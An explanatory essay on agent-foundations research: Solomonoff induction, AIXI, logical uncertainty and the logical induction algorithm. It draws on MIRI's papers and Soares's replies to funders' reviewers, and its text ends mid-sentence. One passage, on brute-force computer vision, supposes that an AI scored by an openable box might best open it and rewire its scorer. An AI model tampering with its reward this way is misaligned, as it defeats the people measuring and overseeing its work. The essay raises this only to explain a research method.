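# Gaps in Formal Models of Good Reasoning About Long Computations and One's Own Source Code

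## What does it mean to say that a model of good reasoning is missing?

A formal model of good reasoning is a mathematical description of what a reasoner ought to believe, and sometimes what it ought to do, given what it has seen. Probability theory is the best-known example. In September 2016 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety, wrote that there are "basic gaps in our models of what it means to do good reasoning". He said this was especially true of reasoning about long-running computations, and "doubly so when those computations are the reasoner's source code", the program that the reasoner runs on.

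Soares made the remark in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016), a point-by-point reply to reviews of MIRI's work. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder then considering a grant to MIRI, had asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three of the institute's papers. The reviewer of a paper on self-reference in theorem-proving software thought the work assumed a powerful future AI that proves theorems about the world and, when it redesigns itself, has to prove theorems about systems that prove theorems. The reviewer doubted that anyone would build such an agent, since real agents would mostly rely on heuristics. Soares called this description of the work more or less right, but emphasized that MIRI was using logic for want of a better tool, since logic is the main one mathematics has for handling claims like "this program outputs 7". On this view, the gap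 concerns any reasoner that has to form an opinion about such a claim, whether or not it ever proves a theorem.

### From two coins to AIXI

Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone takes a coin without looking and tosses it, and it lands heads. The two-headed coin was certain to land heads, while the fair one had an even chance. Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after three heads in a row it is 8/9. The calculation is the same whoever performs it, so it can serve as a standard for measuring how well a gambler or a neural network reasons.

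The drawer example supplied the hypotheses and their starting probabilities. A general theory of learning has to explain where those come from. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed using every possible program as a hypothesis. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow, and it can be written as a string of zeros and ones. Some programs halt, meaning they finish, and others run forever. A universal machine can run any program, given enough time and memory.

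*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out the definition compactly. The probability of seeing a string of bits x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. To predict the next bit, one divides M of the longer string by M of the string so far. This method is Solomonoff induction.

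Suppose the bits so far are 01010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 15 bits long and prints those eight digits, then 1s forever. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so the short program outweighs the long one by 32 to 1, and the predictor assigns probability 32/33, about 97%, to the next bit being 0.

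This preference for short programs gives a strong guarantee. If the 10-bit program really is the source, the probability M gives to the whole sequence can never fall below 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024. That probability at least halves every time the predictor gives the correct next bit a chance of one half or less, so this can happen at most ten times, however long the sequence runs. The same argument works for any program, with its own length in place of the ten. However, no computer can carry out the method exactly. Doing so would require knowing what every program eventually prints, and Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, even whether it halts. Computers can only approximate M, with estimates that approach it from below.

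In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the scheme from prediction to action. In his model, AIXI, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. The agent treats every program that fits its history as a possible environment, weights each by 2^(−length) as before, and picks the action with the highest average total reward, assuming it will keep choosing well afterwards.

As an example, AIXI faces a box with two buttons, and two programs fit everything it has seen so far. Both predict a reward of 1 for each press of the left button. For the right button, the first program, which is 10 bits long, predicts no reward, and the second, which is 12 bits long, predicts 3. The first is 2 bits shorter, so it gets four times the weight, and the expected reward from pressing right is 0.6. With one press remaining, AIXI presses the left button. With ten remaining, it tries the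 right button first. It then has a 4/5 chance of getting nothing from that press and 9 from the rest, and a 1/5 chance of getting 30 in total. The average is 13.2, compared with a certain 10 from always pressing left. AIXI therefore explores to maximize its expected total reward, without a separate rule for exploration.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same weighting of environments, although it does not earn the most in every environment (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) remark that this optimality is nearly true by definition. Even so, they say AIXI gives them the feeling of really understanding how a certain kind of agent works, and that feeling is roughly what researchers want from a formal model.

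### Two ways of not knowing

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program it runs can still be unsure of the output for either of two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and they can resolve it only by looking at the coin. Or they may have all the information they need but not have done the calculation, for example when the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. This is logical uncertainty, and they can resolve it by thinking alone.

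Most practical ignorance is a mixture of empirical and logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that an agent is logically uncertain whenever it asks what a plan would lead to or what a piece of software would do. Bayes' theorem handles uncertainty about a coin toss but not about a digit that a known program will output, because under the standard axioms of probability, anyone who knows the program is treated as already knowing its output.

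Researchers use terms from mathematical logic to make questions of this second kind precise. A formal theory consists of an exact language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines, so a program can check it. Peano arithmetic, the theory used most often in this field, describes the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Its axioms include an infinite family that allows proof by induction, which shows that a property holds for every whole number if it holds for 0 and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n.

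Peano arithmetic can express claims about programs as well as sums. The record of a program's run is a string of symbols, which a number can encode, so "this program outputs 7" becomes a sentence about numbers. If the program does halt with output 7, Peano arithmetic can prove it, if only by reproducing the run step by step. Programs that never halt are harder. For example, a program might check each even number from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It runs for ever exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. No amount of watching it run can establish that. A proof could, but Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent theory of this sort leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted.

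In practice, a person with a question about a program often needs an opinion before either a slow computation or a slow search for proofs can finish.

### The test of unlimited computing power

Many tasks are hard for AI for reasons other than a flaw in the theory of reasoning. To distinguish these from tasks where the theory is at fault, MIRI asked what would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if the programmer had a computer the size of Jupiter. Soares explained this test in a 2015 essay, *MIRI's Approach*.

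A programmer with unlimited computing power could solve computer vision by brute force. If an indestructible box showed pictures, asked questions about them and scored the answers, the programmer could try every program up to some length as a theory of the box, keep those that fit, and give the answers that they predict will score best. The box has to be indestructible because the method uses only the predicted scores, not how a theory arrives at them. If the box could be opened, the best-scoring plan might well be to open it and rewire the scorer. The same method fails when the task is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The programmer would need to identify the carbon atoms in each theory of the world, and in 2015 nobody could say how to do that, even with unlimited computing time.

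Soares's historical case for the test comes from chess. In the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel toured the United States with an automaton that appeared to play the game. Edgar Allan Poe argued in an essay of April 1836, which Pollin (1997) reprints in *April 1836 (Texts)*, that it could not be a pure machine. Poe thought Charles Babbage's calculating engine was conceivable because each step in a calculation follows inevitably from the one before. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from any other, and the opponent is free to disrupt any predetermined sequence. Poe was right that a person was directing the automaton, but his argument from necessity was wrong, and it took a new idea to see why.

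Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, supplied the idea. List every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on until every line of play has ended, as the rules guarantee it must. Mark each ending as a win, a loss or a draw. Then work backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for it, until the value of the present position comes out. The opponent's freedom is no obstacle, because the procedure covers every reply. It is also hopeless in practice. Shannon reckoned about 10^120 lines of play from the opening position, which would keep a machine that examined one every microsecond busy for more than 10^90 years before its first move. So the paper turns to shortcuts: look a few moves ahead, then score the position by rough rules, such as counting a queen as 9 and a pawn as 1. But Shannon could say what the shortcuts were shortcuts to. Poe could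 not have, and for Soares that is the difference between lacking a fast enough machine and lacking a concept. (The contrast between the two is Soares's own. Shannon criticised Poe for something else, the assumption that a machine able to win sometimes could as easily be made to win always.)

Two commenters on the essay questioned this test. One suggested that lots of computing power might make a problem harder instead of easier, and Soares replied that spare computing power can always go unused. The other accepted that point but objected that assuming limitless computing power can still lead researchers to study the wrong questions. A real system with limited resources, the commenter argued, will use several rough models of the world, so a puzzle about what happens when it discovers the one true model may never arise. The success of one idealisation in chess, where the rules are known and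 the player stands apart from the board, does little to answer this second objection.

The test is also awkward to apply to logical uncertainty, because anyone with truly unlimited computing power could compute the 87,653rd digit of π and would not need an opinion about it. The gap appears only when the computer is finite, however huge, and faces questions that need more computation than it can do. Soares asked for a method that a programmer could write down for that situation, even if it ran absurdly slowly. The existing ideal methods do not meet even this standard. In Soares's example, a Solomonoff predictor reads a stream of bits, each recording whether some arithmetical sentence is true. It effectively treats the infinitely many induction axioms of Peano arithmetic as independent and gives probability zero to their all being true, so it cannot then take them as given and reason from them.

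### The two gaps

Shannon's paper contains an example of the reasoning that the models leave out. The rules of chess determine whether perfect play from the opening position ends in a win or a draw. Shannon knew the rules completely but could only suppose, from games between masters, that the answer was a draw. This was a sensible inference, but neither Bayes' theorem nor Solomonoff's formula accounts for it, because both assume that every computation is already finished. Bayes' theorem takes as given the exact probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, however much work it would take to derive, and Solomonoff's formula sums over programs as if their outputs were already known. Neither provides a rule for how confident to be that a program still running will output 7, or for how that confidence should change as the reasoner thinks for longer.

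The models also place the reasoner outside its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and liken it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. AIXI considers only environments that a program could generate or approximate from below, and AIXI is harder to compute than any of them, so none of them contains AIXI. The missing piece here is an account of how a reasoner should form beliefs about a world that contains it, is larger than it, and carries out its thinking as one physical process among many. A reasoner that asks what its own source code will output needs both missing pieces, because that computation is part of its world and is still running while it asks.

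## Why can't ordinary probability theory express doubt about a computation?

Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not calculated the digit has no reason to favour any of the ten possible digits, so they would naturally give D a probability of about 10%, but the standard axioms of probability do not allow that answer.

When applied to the sentences of a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the axioms of probability reduce to two rules. Every theorem has probability 1, and if the theory proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. An assignment of probabilities that obeys both rules is called coherent.

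Suppose D is true. A long enough calculation then proves it, so arithmetic also proves the weaker claim "if 1 + 1 = 2, then D". This means that "1 + 1 = 2" and "not D" cannot both be true, so their probabilities add, and the total cannot exceed 1:

P(1 + 1 = 2) + P(not D) ≤ 1.

Since P(not D) is 1 − P(D), it follows that P(D) is at least P(1 + 1 = 2). Garrabrant and colleagues write in *Logical Induction* that a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If D is false, the same argument applied to "not D" forces P(D) down to 0. P(D) must therefore be 0 or 1, and only someone who already knows the digit can tell which. This built-in assumption is called logical omniscience.

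The argument applies to any program that halts, not just to the example of π. Peano arithmetic can prove the program's output, so a coherent reasoner is certain of it. The reasoner can't learn anything by running the program, because conditioning on a statement that already has probability 1 changes no other probability.

The best-known argument for the axioms rests on the same assumption. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks the laws of probability is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if D is true, and a reasoner prices it at 10 cents. A bookmaker who has calculated that D is true can buy the ticket and be certain to gain 90 cents. According to *Logical Induction*, the philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the standard implausibly strong, because a reasoner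 can lose merely by not knowing a logical fact that the bookmaker knows.

This problem is easy to avoid, because a probability distribution over statements does not have to be coherent, as a reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project pointed out. Soares agreed that one can name one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and leave them uncorrelated, since the names are only labels. The reasoner could then give "the digit is 7" a probability of 10% and "the digit is not 7" a probability of 50%. But if it later learned that the digit is 7, it would still give "the digit is not 7" a probability of 50%.

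Probabilities that treat statements as unrelated labels don't help an agent reason about a computation it hasn't run. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives the example of an agent choosing between two sorting programs, quicksort and mergesort, for a particular set of data. The agent knows that quicksort is usually faster. It could run both to see which is faster on this data, but that would defeat the purpose of choosing. It needs to apply its general knowledge to the particular claim, which it can't do if the two are treated as unrelated. A useful theory therefore has to keep some of the logical connections between statements and give up others.

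### Earlier proposals

Statisticians and philosophers saw the problem long before AI researchers took it up. *Logical Induction* traces it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited time and asked that the method be one a machine could carry out. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another weakening in 1967. In the version Garrabrant and colleagues describe, the rule that P(A) cannot exceed P(B) when A implies B applies only once the reasoner has proved the implication. Before the calculation, a reasoner may therefore give D a probability of 10% or 99.9%. Hacking's relaxation permits doubt but does not specify how much is reasonable while the calculation is unfinished.

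Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, came closer to that question, also in 1967. *Logical Induction* credits Savage with an early form of the idea that a good reasoner should match its confidence in a claim to how often similar claims are true. The 10% for a digit of π comes from this idea. Savage also wanted probability theory to account for the effort of thinking. Neither idea includes a rule for deciding which claims count as similar or when more thinking is worth the effort.

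In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman instead kept coherence in full. He showed that every coherent assignment of probabilities is equivalent to a weighted mixture of the complete and consistent ways of labelling sentences true or false that agree with the axioms. Sentences that the axioms prove are true in all of these labellings, so they get probability 1. Only sentences that the axioms leave undecided can get a probability between 0 and 1. This describes the beliefs a reasoner could reach after thinking forever, but not the beliefs it should hold along the way. Much later work made the same choice. Garrabrant explained in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) that a common approach was to assume omniscience and assign probabilities only to sentences independent of the axioms.

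Daniel Garber approached the subject in 1983 through the history of science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein's general relativity explained the shift, physicists counted the old observation as strong evidence for the new theory. This is hard to account for with Bayes' theorem, because an observation that is already certain cannot raise the probability of anything. Physicists did learn a logical fact, that the new theory implies the old observation, but a logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as it considered the theory. Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested that solving the problem of logical omniscience would also shed light on this puzzle. Garrabrant and colleagues report that Eells later found flaws in Garber's arguments. Even if the diagnosis is right, a theory of reasoning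 would still have to specify how probable the logical fact was before anyone derived it.

### Limits on any full solution

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a formal theory of learning from evidence to use a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses. He also wanted its probabilities to be in some sense accessible, so that the theory could serve as a design for a learning machine. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, showed that these two requirements conflict badly once the language includes arithmetic.

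They measure accessibility in levels. The lowest level contains computable probabilities, which a program can work out to any requested accuracy. The next level adds probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit. The program prints a series of guesses that settle on the right value, but nothing ever shows how close the latest guess is. Higher levels include quantities that no program can approach even in this way but that some formula of arithmetic still defines. Quantities that no such formula defines lie above all the levels.

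The framework they examine first comes from Gaifman and Marc Snir, who in 1982 added predicates for empirical facts to the language of arithmetic. Gaifman and Snir gave probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, whether or not it has a proof, on the view that arithmetic is only the background for stating hypotheses about experience. Such probabilities are off the ladder altogether. If a formula defined them, then "this sentence has probability 1" would pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. (With such a formula one could build a sentence that denies its own truth, which would be true exactly if it were false.)

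Gaifman and Snir knew this and had essentially stated the result without proof. They therefore required only a formula that defines the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, since these determine all the other probabilities. Mercier and colleagues reply that this discards the arithmetic, which was included to make the language rich.

They trace the trouble to a harmless-looking assumption called the Gaifman condition. It sets the probability that some number has a property equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number up to n has it. Equivalently, the probability that every number has a property is the limit of the probability that all numbers up to n have it. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. We can check each even number by arithmetic, so each case has probability 1, and so does any finite batch of cases. The limit is therefore also 1, and the reasoner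 must be certain of the conjecture whether or not a proof exists. Repeating the argument for more complicated sentences forces the probability of every arithmetical sentence to equal its truth value, which brings back Tarski's theorem. Deleting the condition is not enough, because it follows from the other axioms as long as every model under consideration contains only the ordinary whole numbers.

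Mercier and colleagues therefore drop both and require certainty only about what Peano arithmetic can prove, which is coherence as defined above. This brings the probabilities back onto the ladder. One example uses a procedure that goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless its negation follows from the axioms and the sentences already accepted, in which case it accepts the negation. No program can always tell whether a negation follows, but a program can assume it doesn't until it finds a proof, and then revise. Each decision eventually settles, so the result lies one rung above the bottom. Giving accepted sentences probability 1 and the rest 0 would leave nothing for evidence to change, so the construction runs the procedure several times from different empirical assumptions and takes a weighted average of the outcomes, which can respond to evidence.

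No program can compute a coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic. Suppose one could. The first sentence, its negation, or both must have positive probability, and the program could find one that does by computing both probabilities to greater and greater accuracy. It could keep that one, then choose the second sentence or its negation so that both choices together have positive probability, and so on. It would end up deciding every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

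Statisticians also rely on results about the long run, but they can usually say how fast an estimate improves as the sample grows. There is no such guarantee about how the guesses here improve with computing time, so Mercier and colleagues find the comparison with statistics too generous.

These results apply to an assignment that already treats every theorem as certain. They do not rule out a process whose probabilities are incoherent at every finite stage and become coherent only in the limit. But any limit that a program can approach is definable in arithmetic, so by these results it cannot be coherent and also satisfy the Gaifman condition. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a stronger conflict in 2013. According to *Logical Induction*, they showed that no computable process can approach beliefs that are coherent even in a weak sense while also avoiding certainty about unproved claims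 and coming to believe a generalisation fully after seeing all its instances.

### Respecting logical relations before there is a proof

In 2012 Demski had described a computable process of this kind, with probabilities that converge to a coherent assignment. But convergence doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are useful before a computation finishes. For example, a convergent process could assign 100% both to the claim that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and to the claim that it outputs 1, and correct itself only when the program finishes.

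*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) adds a requirement about fast programs that print an endless series of triples of sentences, where arithmetic can prove that exactly one sentence in each triple is true. For some function f, the nth triple might be "f(n) is 0", "f(n) is 1" and "f(n) is neither". A program is fast if the time it takes to reach the nth triple grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The probabilities that the process gives to the nth triple at its nth stage must add up to a total that approaches 1 as n grows. The proofs that exactly one sentence in each triple is true may grow in length faster than exponentially, so the process has to respect the pattern long before it could verify each case. It follows that if a fast program prints only theorems, the probability that the process gives to the nth theorem at its nth stage approaches 1, however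 long the proofs are.

At stage n, their algorithm, a variant of Demski's, draws 2^n programs at random, favoring short ones, and runs each for 2^n steps. It reads each output as a list of claims and considers the lists one by one, accepting each unless it can prove, within a limit on proof length, that the list conflicts with the axioms or with the lists already accepted. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims. With so many draws, a short program that prints only theorems is almost certain to appear eventually, and at late enough stages the check rejects the false lists that might have blocked it.

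The guarantee concerns the number of stages, and a single stage can take exponential time or worse. Another Open Philanthropy reviewer noted that such a system could still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. Soares did not dispute this and described the work as an attempt to fill the most basic gaps with simple models.

*Inductive Coherence* also concedes that there is no reason to expect the algorithm to assign a probability of 10% to the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7. The lottery checks lists for contradictions but doesn't count how often similar claims have turned out to be true.

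### Learning how often similar claims are true

A test for this second ability already existed in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015). It uses a sequence of numbers that grows too fast to calculate. The first is 3^3, or 27. The second is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of that many 3s, each the exponent of the one below it, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. All these numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, which means that a fraction log₁₀(1 + 1/d) of the powers begin with the digit d. For the digit 1, this is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. A method passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to the nth number beginning with a 1 approaches this value as n grows, within a time limit that rules out computing the numbers themselves.

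A programmer could pass the test by typing in 0.30103. The aim is a general method that finds the figure itself, and the hard part is choosing what to compare a claim with. "This number is divisible by 3" is true of a third of all whole numbers, but adding up a number's digits quickly shows whether it is true of that number, so one third is a poor estimate for any particular case. The 2015 algorithm therefore looks for a simple class of sentences that contains the one in question, such that no short, fast program can pick out a subset with a noticeably different share of true sentences. It then uses the share of true sentences in the whole class as its estimate. This provably works for any sequence that looks random in this sense. It is a conjecture that the first digits of these enormous numbers look random, but Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) remark in *Asymptotic Logical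 Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, the conference version, that any other sufficiently fast-growing sequence that obeys Benford's law would serve as well.

The next step was to treat the problem as learning from delayed answers. A reasoner sees the results of small computations and has to predict the results of large ones, which arrive after delays that keep growing. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) showed in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* that the usual way of choosing between forecasters, keeping a running total of their errors, fails under these delays.

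In their example, someone tosses a fair coin and asks for one prediction of the result. A second toss calls for ten predictions, a third for a hundred, and so on, and each result stays hidden until all the predictions about it are in. The best forecast is always 50%, which has a penalty of 0.25 per prediction if the penalty is the square of the error. A forecaster who always predicts heads with certainty has a penalty of 0 per prediction when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails. Suppose the first three tosses are tails and the fourth is heads. After 1,111 predictions, the total penalty is 277.75 for the 50% forecaster and 111 for the one who always predicts heads. If the fifth toss is tails, the totals become 2,777.75 and 10,111. Because the latest toss always outweighs all the earlier ones together, the forecaster with the lower total can keep changing forever.

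An Open Philanthropy reviewer asked why the paper did not use a standard method that averages the forecasters and gives less weight to those with larger losses. Soares answered that in this example the method's probability of heads would be close to 1 by the end of each long run of heads and close to 0 by the end of each long run of tails. Counting later predictions less fixes this case, but the method fails again if the runs lengthen faster.

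The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions where they differ, and counts a new prediction only after the outcome of the last counted one is known. That leaves one prediction per toss. After the same five tosses, the sensible forecaster has a total loss of 1.25 and the gambler has a total loss of 4. EvOp then follows the forecaster with the best worst-case result in these comparisons. On any part of the sequence where one of the available forecasters gives the ideal probabilities, EvOp's predictions eventually become as good as that forecaster's.

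This guarantee is narrow and does not apply when the best available forecaster is merely good. The paper calls its own bounds on how long learning takes worse than weak. A reviewer also found gaps in the proof, which Taylor filled in a later note. More seriously, the proof covers sequences that really are random, whereas the digits of π are fixed. Extending it to fixed sequences would require defining what it means for a sequence to look random to every forecaster with limited time, and Garrabrant and colleagues had no satisfactory definition.

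### Why the two methods did not combine

Unlike the lottery, EvOp gave no reason to expect that its probabilities for a claim and the claim's negation would add up to about 1. The earlier Benford algorithm had a similar defect. It learns from claims that proofs have already settled, so its probabilities converge for any sentence that the axioms prove or refute. But it is not clear that its probabilities converge for a sentence that the axioms leave open.

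Two simple ways of combining the methods don't work. Averaging their answers loses what each method gets right, because the average of 10% and an arbitrary number is generally not 10%, and if one method's probabilities total 1 and the other's total 1.2, the averages total 1.1. Using frequencies for digits and logic for everything else fails on a sentence such as "the digit is a 7 or this program halts", whose probability must be at least that of each part. In April 2016 MIRI wrote that the two solutions appeared "quite difficult to reconcile", and posed as an open problem whether a single algorithm could do both, which nobody had proved impossible.

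Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* dates the decisive idea to a walk to work two months earlier, in February 2016. Suppose a reasoner's probabilities are prices at which anyone may bet. If the reasoner either misjudges frequencies or ignores logical relations, some gambler who starts with limited money can grow rich without limit by betting against it. Ruling out this kind of loss therefore ensures that the reasoner judges frequencies well and respects logical relations, and logical induction is built on that requirement.

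## How does logical induction assign probabilities to computations that have not finished?

Logical induction treats a probability as a price. A reasoner that gives 30% to the claim that a program will output 7 must be willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no fast betting program can win an unlimited amount from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount. This is weaker than de Finetti's requirement that a reasoner avoid every sure loss, which only a logically omniscient reasoner can meet. They proved that an algorithm can meet their weaker requirement, and that any reasoner that does will eventually predict many computations long before they finish.

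### Theorems, prices and traders

The algorithm runs in numbered steps called days, each of which can contain any amount of computation. Each day, a theorem-proving program called the deductive process adds a finite number of theorems to a list, written Dₙ on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. This program is reliable but slow, and logical induction aims to assign sensible probabilities to claims the program has not reached yet.

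The reasoner publishes a list of prices each day. The price on day n of a share in the sentence φ, written Pₙ(φ), is also the probability the reasoner gives φ that day. In the algorithm described below, only finitely many prices are nonzero on any given day, so a computer can write out the whole list.

A trader is a betting program. For each day n, it produces a rule that sets how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, based on all prices up to and including that day's. The program must write out this rule in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit for convenience. A tighter limit, such as n², would give a less capable reasoner that needs less computation.

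The rule must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. For example, a trader may sell nothing at 10 cents, half a share at 11 cents, and a full share at 12 cents, but it may not jump from selling nothing to selling a full share as soon as the price rises above 10 cents.

A trader can profit without forecasting whether a sentence is true. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 45. A trader can buy the first, sell the second and keep 5 cents whether φ is true or false, without knowing what φ means. Each forecaster that EvOp compared had to supply a probability, whereas a trader can contribute one small piece of logic, and the prices combine many such pieces.

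### What counts as beating the market

A trader's winnings are hard to determine while claims remain unproved, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every case that is still open. A world, W, labels each sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if the labels obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and make every theorem in Dₙ true. In a given world, a trader is worth its cash, plus $1 for each share it holds in a true sentence, minus $1 for each share it has sold in one.

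Write Tᵢ for the trade on day i. A trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, W is any world plausible on day n }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible winnings grow past every sum. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient, continuous trader exploits them, and a reasoner that publishes such prices is a logical inductor.

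For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process proves the sentence, each share might be worthless, so the trader has risked a finite sum. After the proof, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but leave φ and ψ undecided. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of theorems, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this purchase forever.

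### A thousand bets on π

The usual illustration of logical induction is the claim "the nth digit of π is a 7", but it needs some care. A program can calculate the nth digit in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, so a trader could know the answer on day n. An inductor's price for that claim on that day must therefore end up close to 0 or 1, not 10%. A better example uses digits that are out of reach. Let the claim for day n be that digit number 10ⁿ is a 7, and assume that no fast method predicts these digits, a tenth of which are 7s. (Garrabrant and colleagues use a function that grows much faster still.)

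Suppose the market prices each of these claims at 15 cents. A trader sells one share, collects 15 cents, and waits until the deductive process settles the claim before selling a share in a later one. It can lose at most 85 cents on any open bet. After 1,000 sales it has collected $150 and paid out about $100, a gain of about $50. If the market never corrects the price, the gain grows without limit.

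The trader has to wait for each answer because the criterion values its open bets in every plausible world. If it sold all 1,000 shares at once, it would be down $850 in the plausible world where all those digits are 7s. If it kept selling without waiting, its possible losses would have no limit, and it would not count as exploiting the market even if it was right about the digits.

A trader that waits for each claim to be settled before selling again will trade very rarely. If the process needs about 10ⁿ days to settle the claim from day n, a trader that sells on day 1 sells again on day 10, then on day 10^10, then on day 10^(10^10). The thousandth sale comes on a day whose number is a tower of 999 tens, each the exponent of the one below. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed such traders to make the proofs easy, and that cleverer ones could profit sooner. Still, a gain of $50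 doesn't violate the logical induction criterion, so a market could misprice a thousand digits, correct itself, and still be a logical inductor.

### Setting prices that no trader can beat

The algorithm has to set prices that defeat infinitely many traders, so it combines them all into one. Each trader also reacts to those prices, so the algorithm finds prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

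The algorithm begins by listing the traders. No program can tell in general whether another program is fast enough, so the list pairs every program with every permitted time limit, which ensures that it includes every efficient trader. Each day the algorithm runs a trader's program up to its limit, and if the program has not produced a valid rule by then, that trader makes no trade.

Next, the algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It shrinks any trade that could take a copy over its budget in some plausible world. Suppose a copy with a $5 budget is already down $3 in one world, and today's trade would lose another $4 there. The algorithm halves the trade so that the copy can lose only its remaining $2. If a copy has lost its whole budget in some plausible world, it stops trading. If a trader's possible losses always stay below $5, its $5 copy trades as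 the trader would without a budget.

The algorithm then pools all the copies into a single firm. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins on day k. (Once a budget is larger than anything the trader could have lost so far, it has no effect, so the algorithm can add up the remaining copies in one step.) The most the firm can ever lose is the sum of all the budgets times their weights,

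Σ b · 2^(−k−b) = $2,

where k and b each run over 1, 2, 3 and so on. If some trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited winnings while losing at most $2 on everything else. The firm would then exploit the market as well. It is therefore enough to defeat the firm.

To see how prices can do this, suppose the firm contains only two traders, with weights 1/2 and 1/4, and there is only one sentence to bet on. At price p, the first trader wants to buy 0.7 − p shares and the second 0.1 − p, where a negative number means selling. The firm's order is

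½(0.7 − p) + ¼(0.1 − p) = 0.375 − 0.75p,

which is zero when the price is 50 cents. At that price the first trader's purchase of a tenth of a share cancels the second's sale of a tenth.

With many sentences, the price of one can affect the orders for another, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together. Let V be a list of prices and T(V)(φ) the firm's order for φ at those prices. Consider the operation that replaces each price V(φ) with

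max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)(φ))).

This raises the price of whatever the firm buys, lowers the price of whatever it sells, and keeps the results between 0 and 1. The operation is continuous because the traders are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. If the firm still buys a share at those prices, the share must already cost $1, and if it sells one, the price must already be $0, so neither trade can make money in any world.

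The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be. Over all days, these gains total at most $1. Because the firm's winnings have an upper limit, it does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader in it.

### Where the prices end up

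The first group of theorems concerns the price of a single sentence as the days go on forever. Every price converges, which means that the limit

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ) as n → ∞

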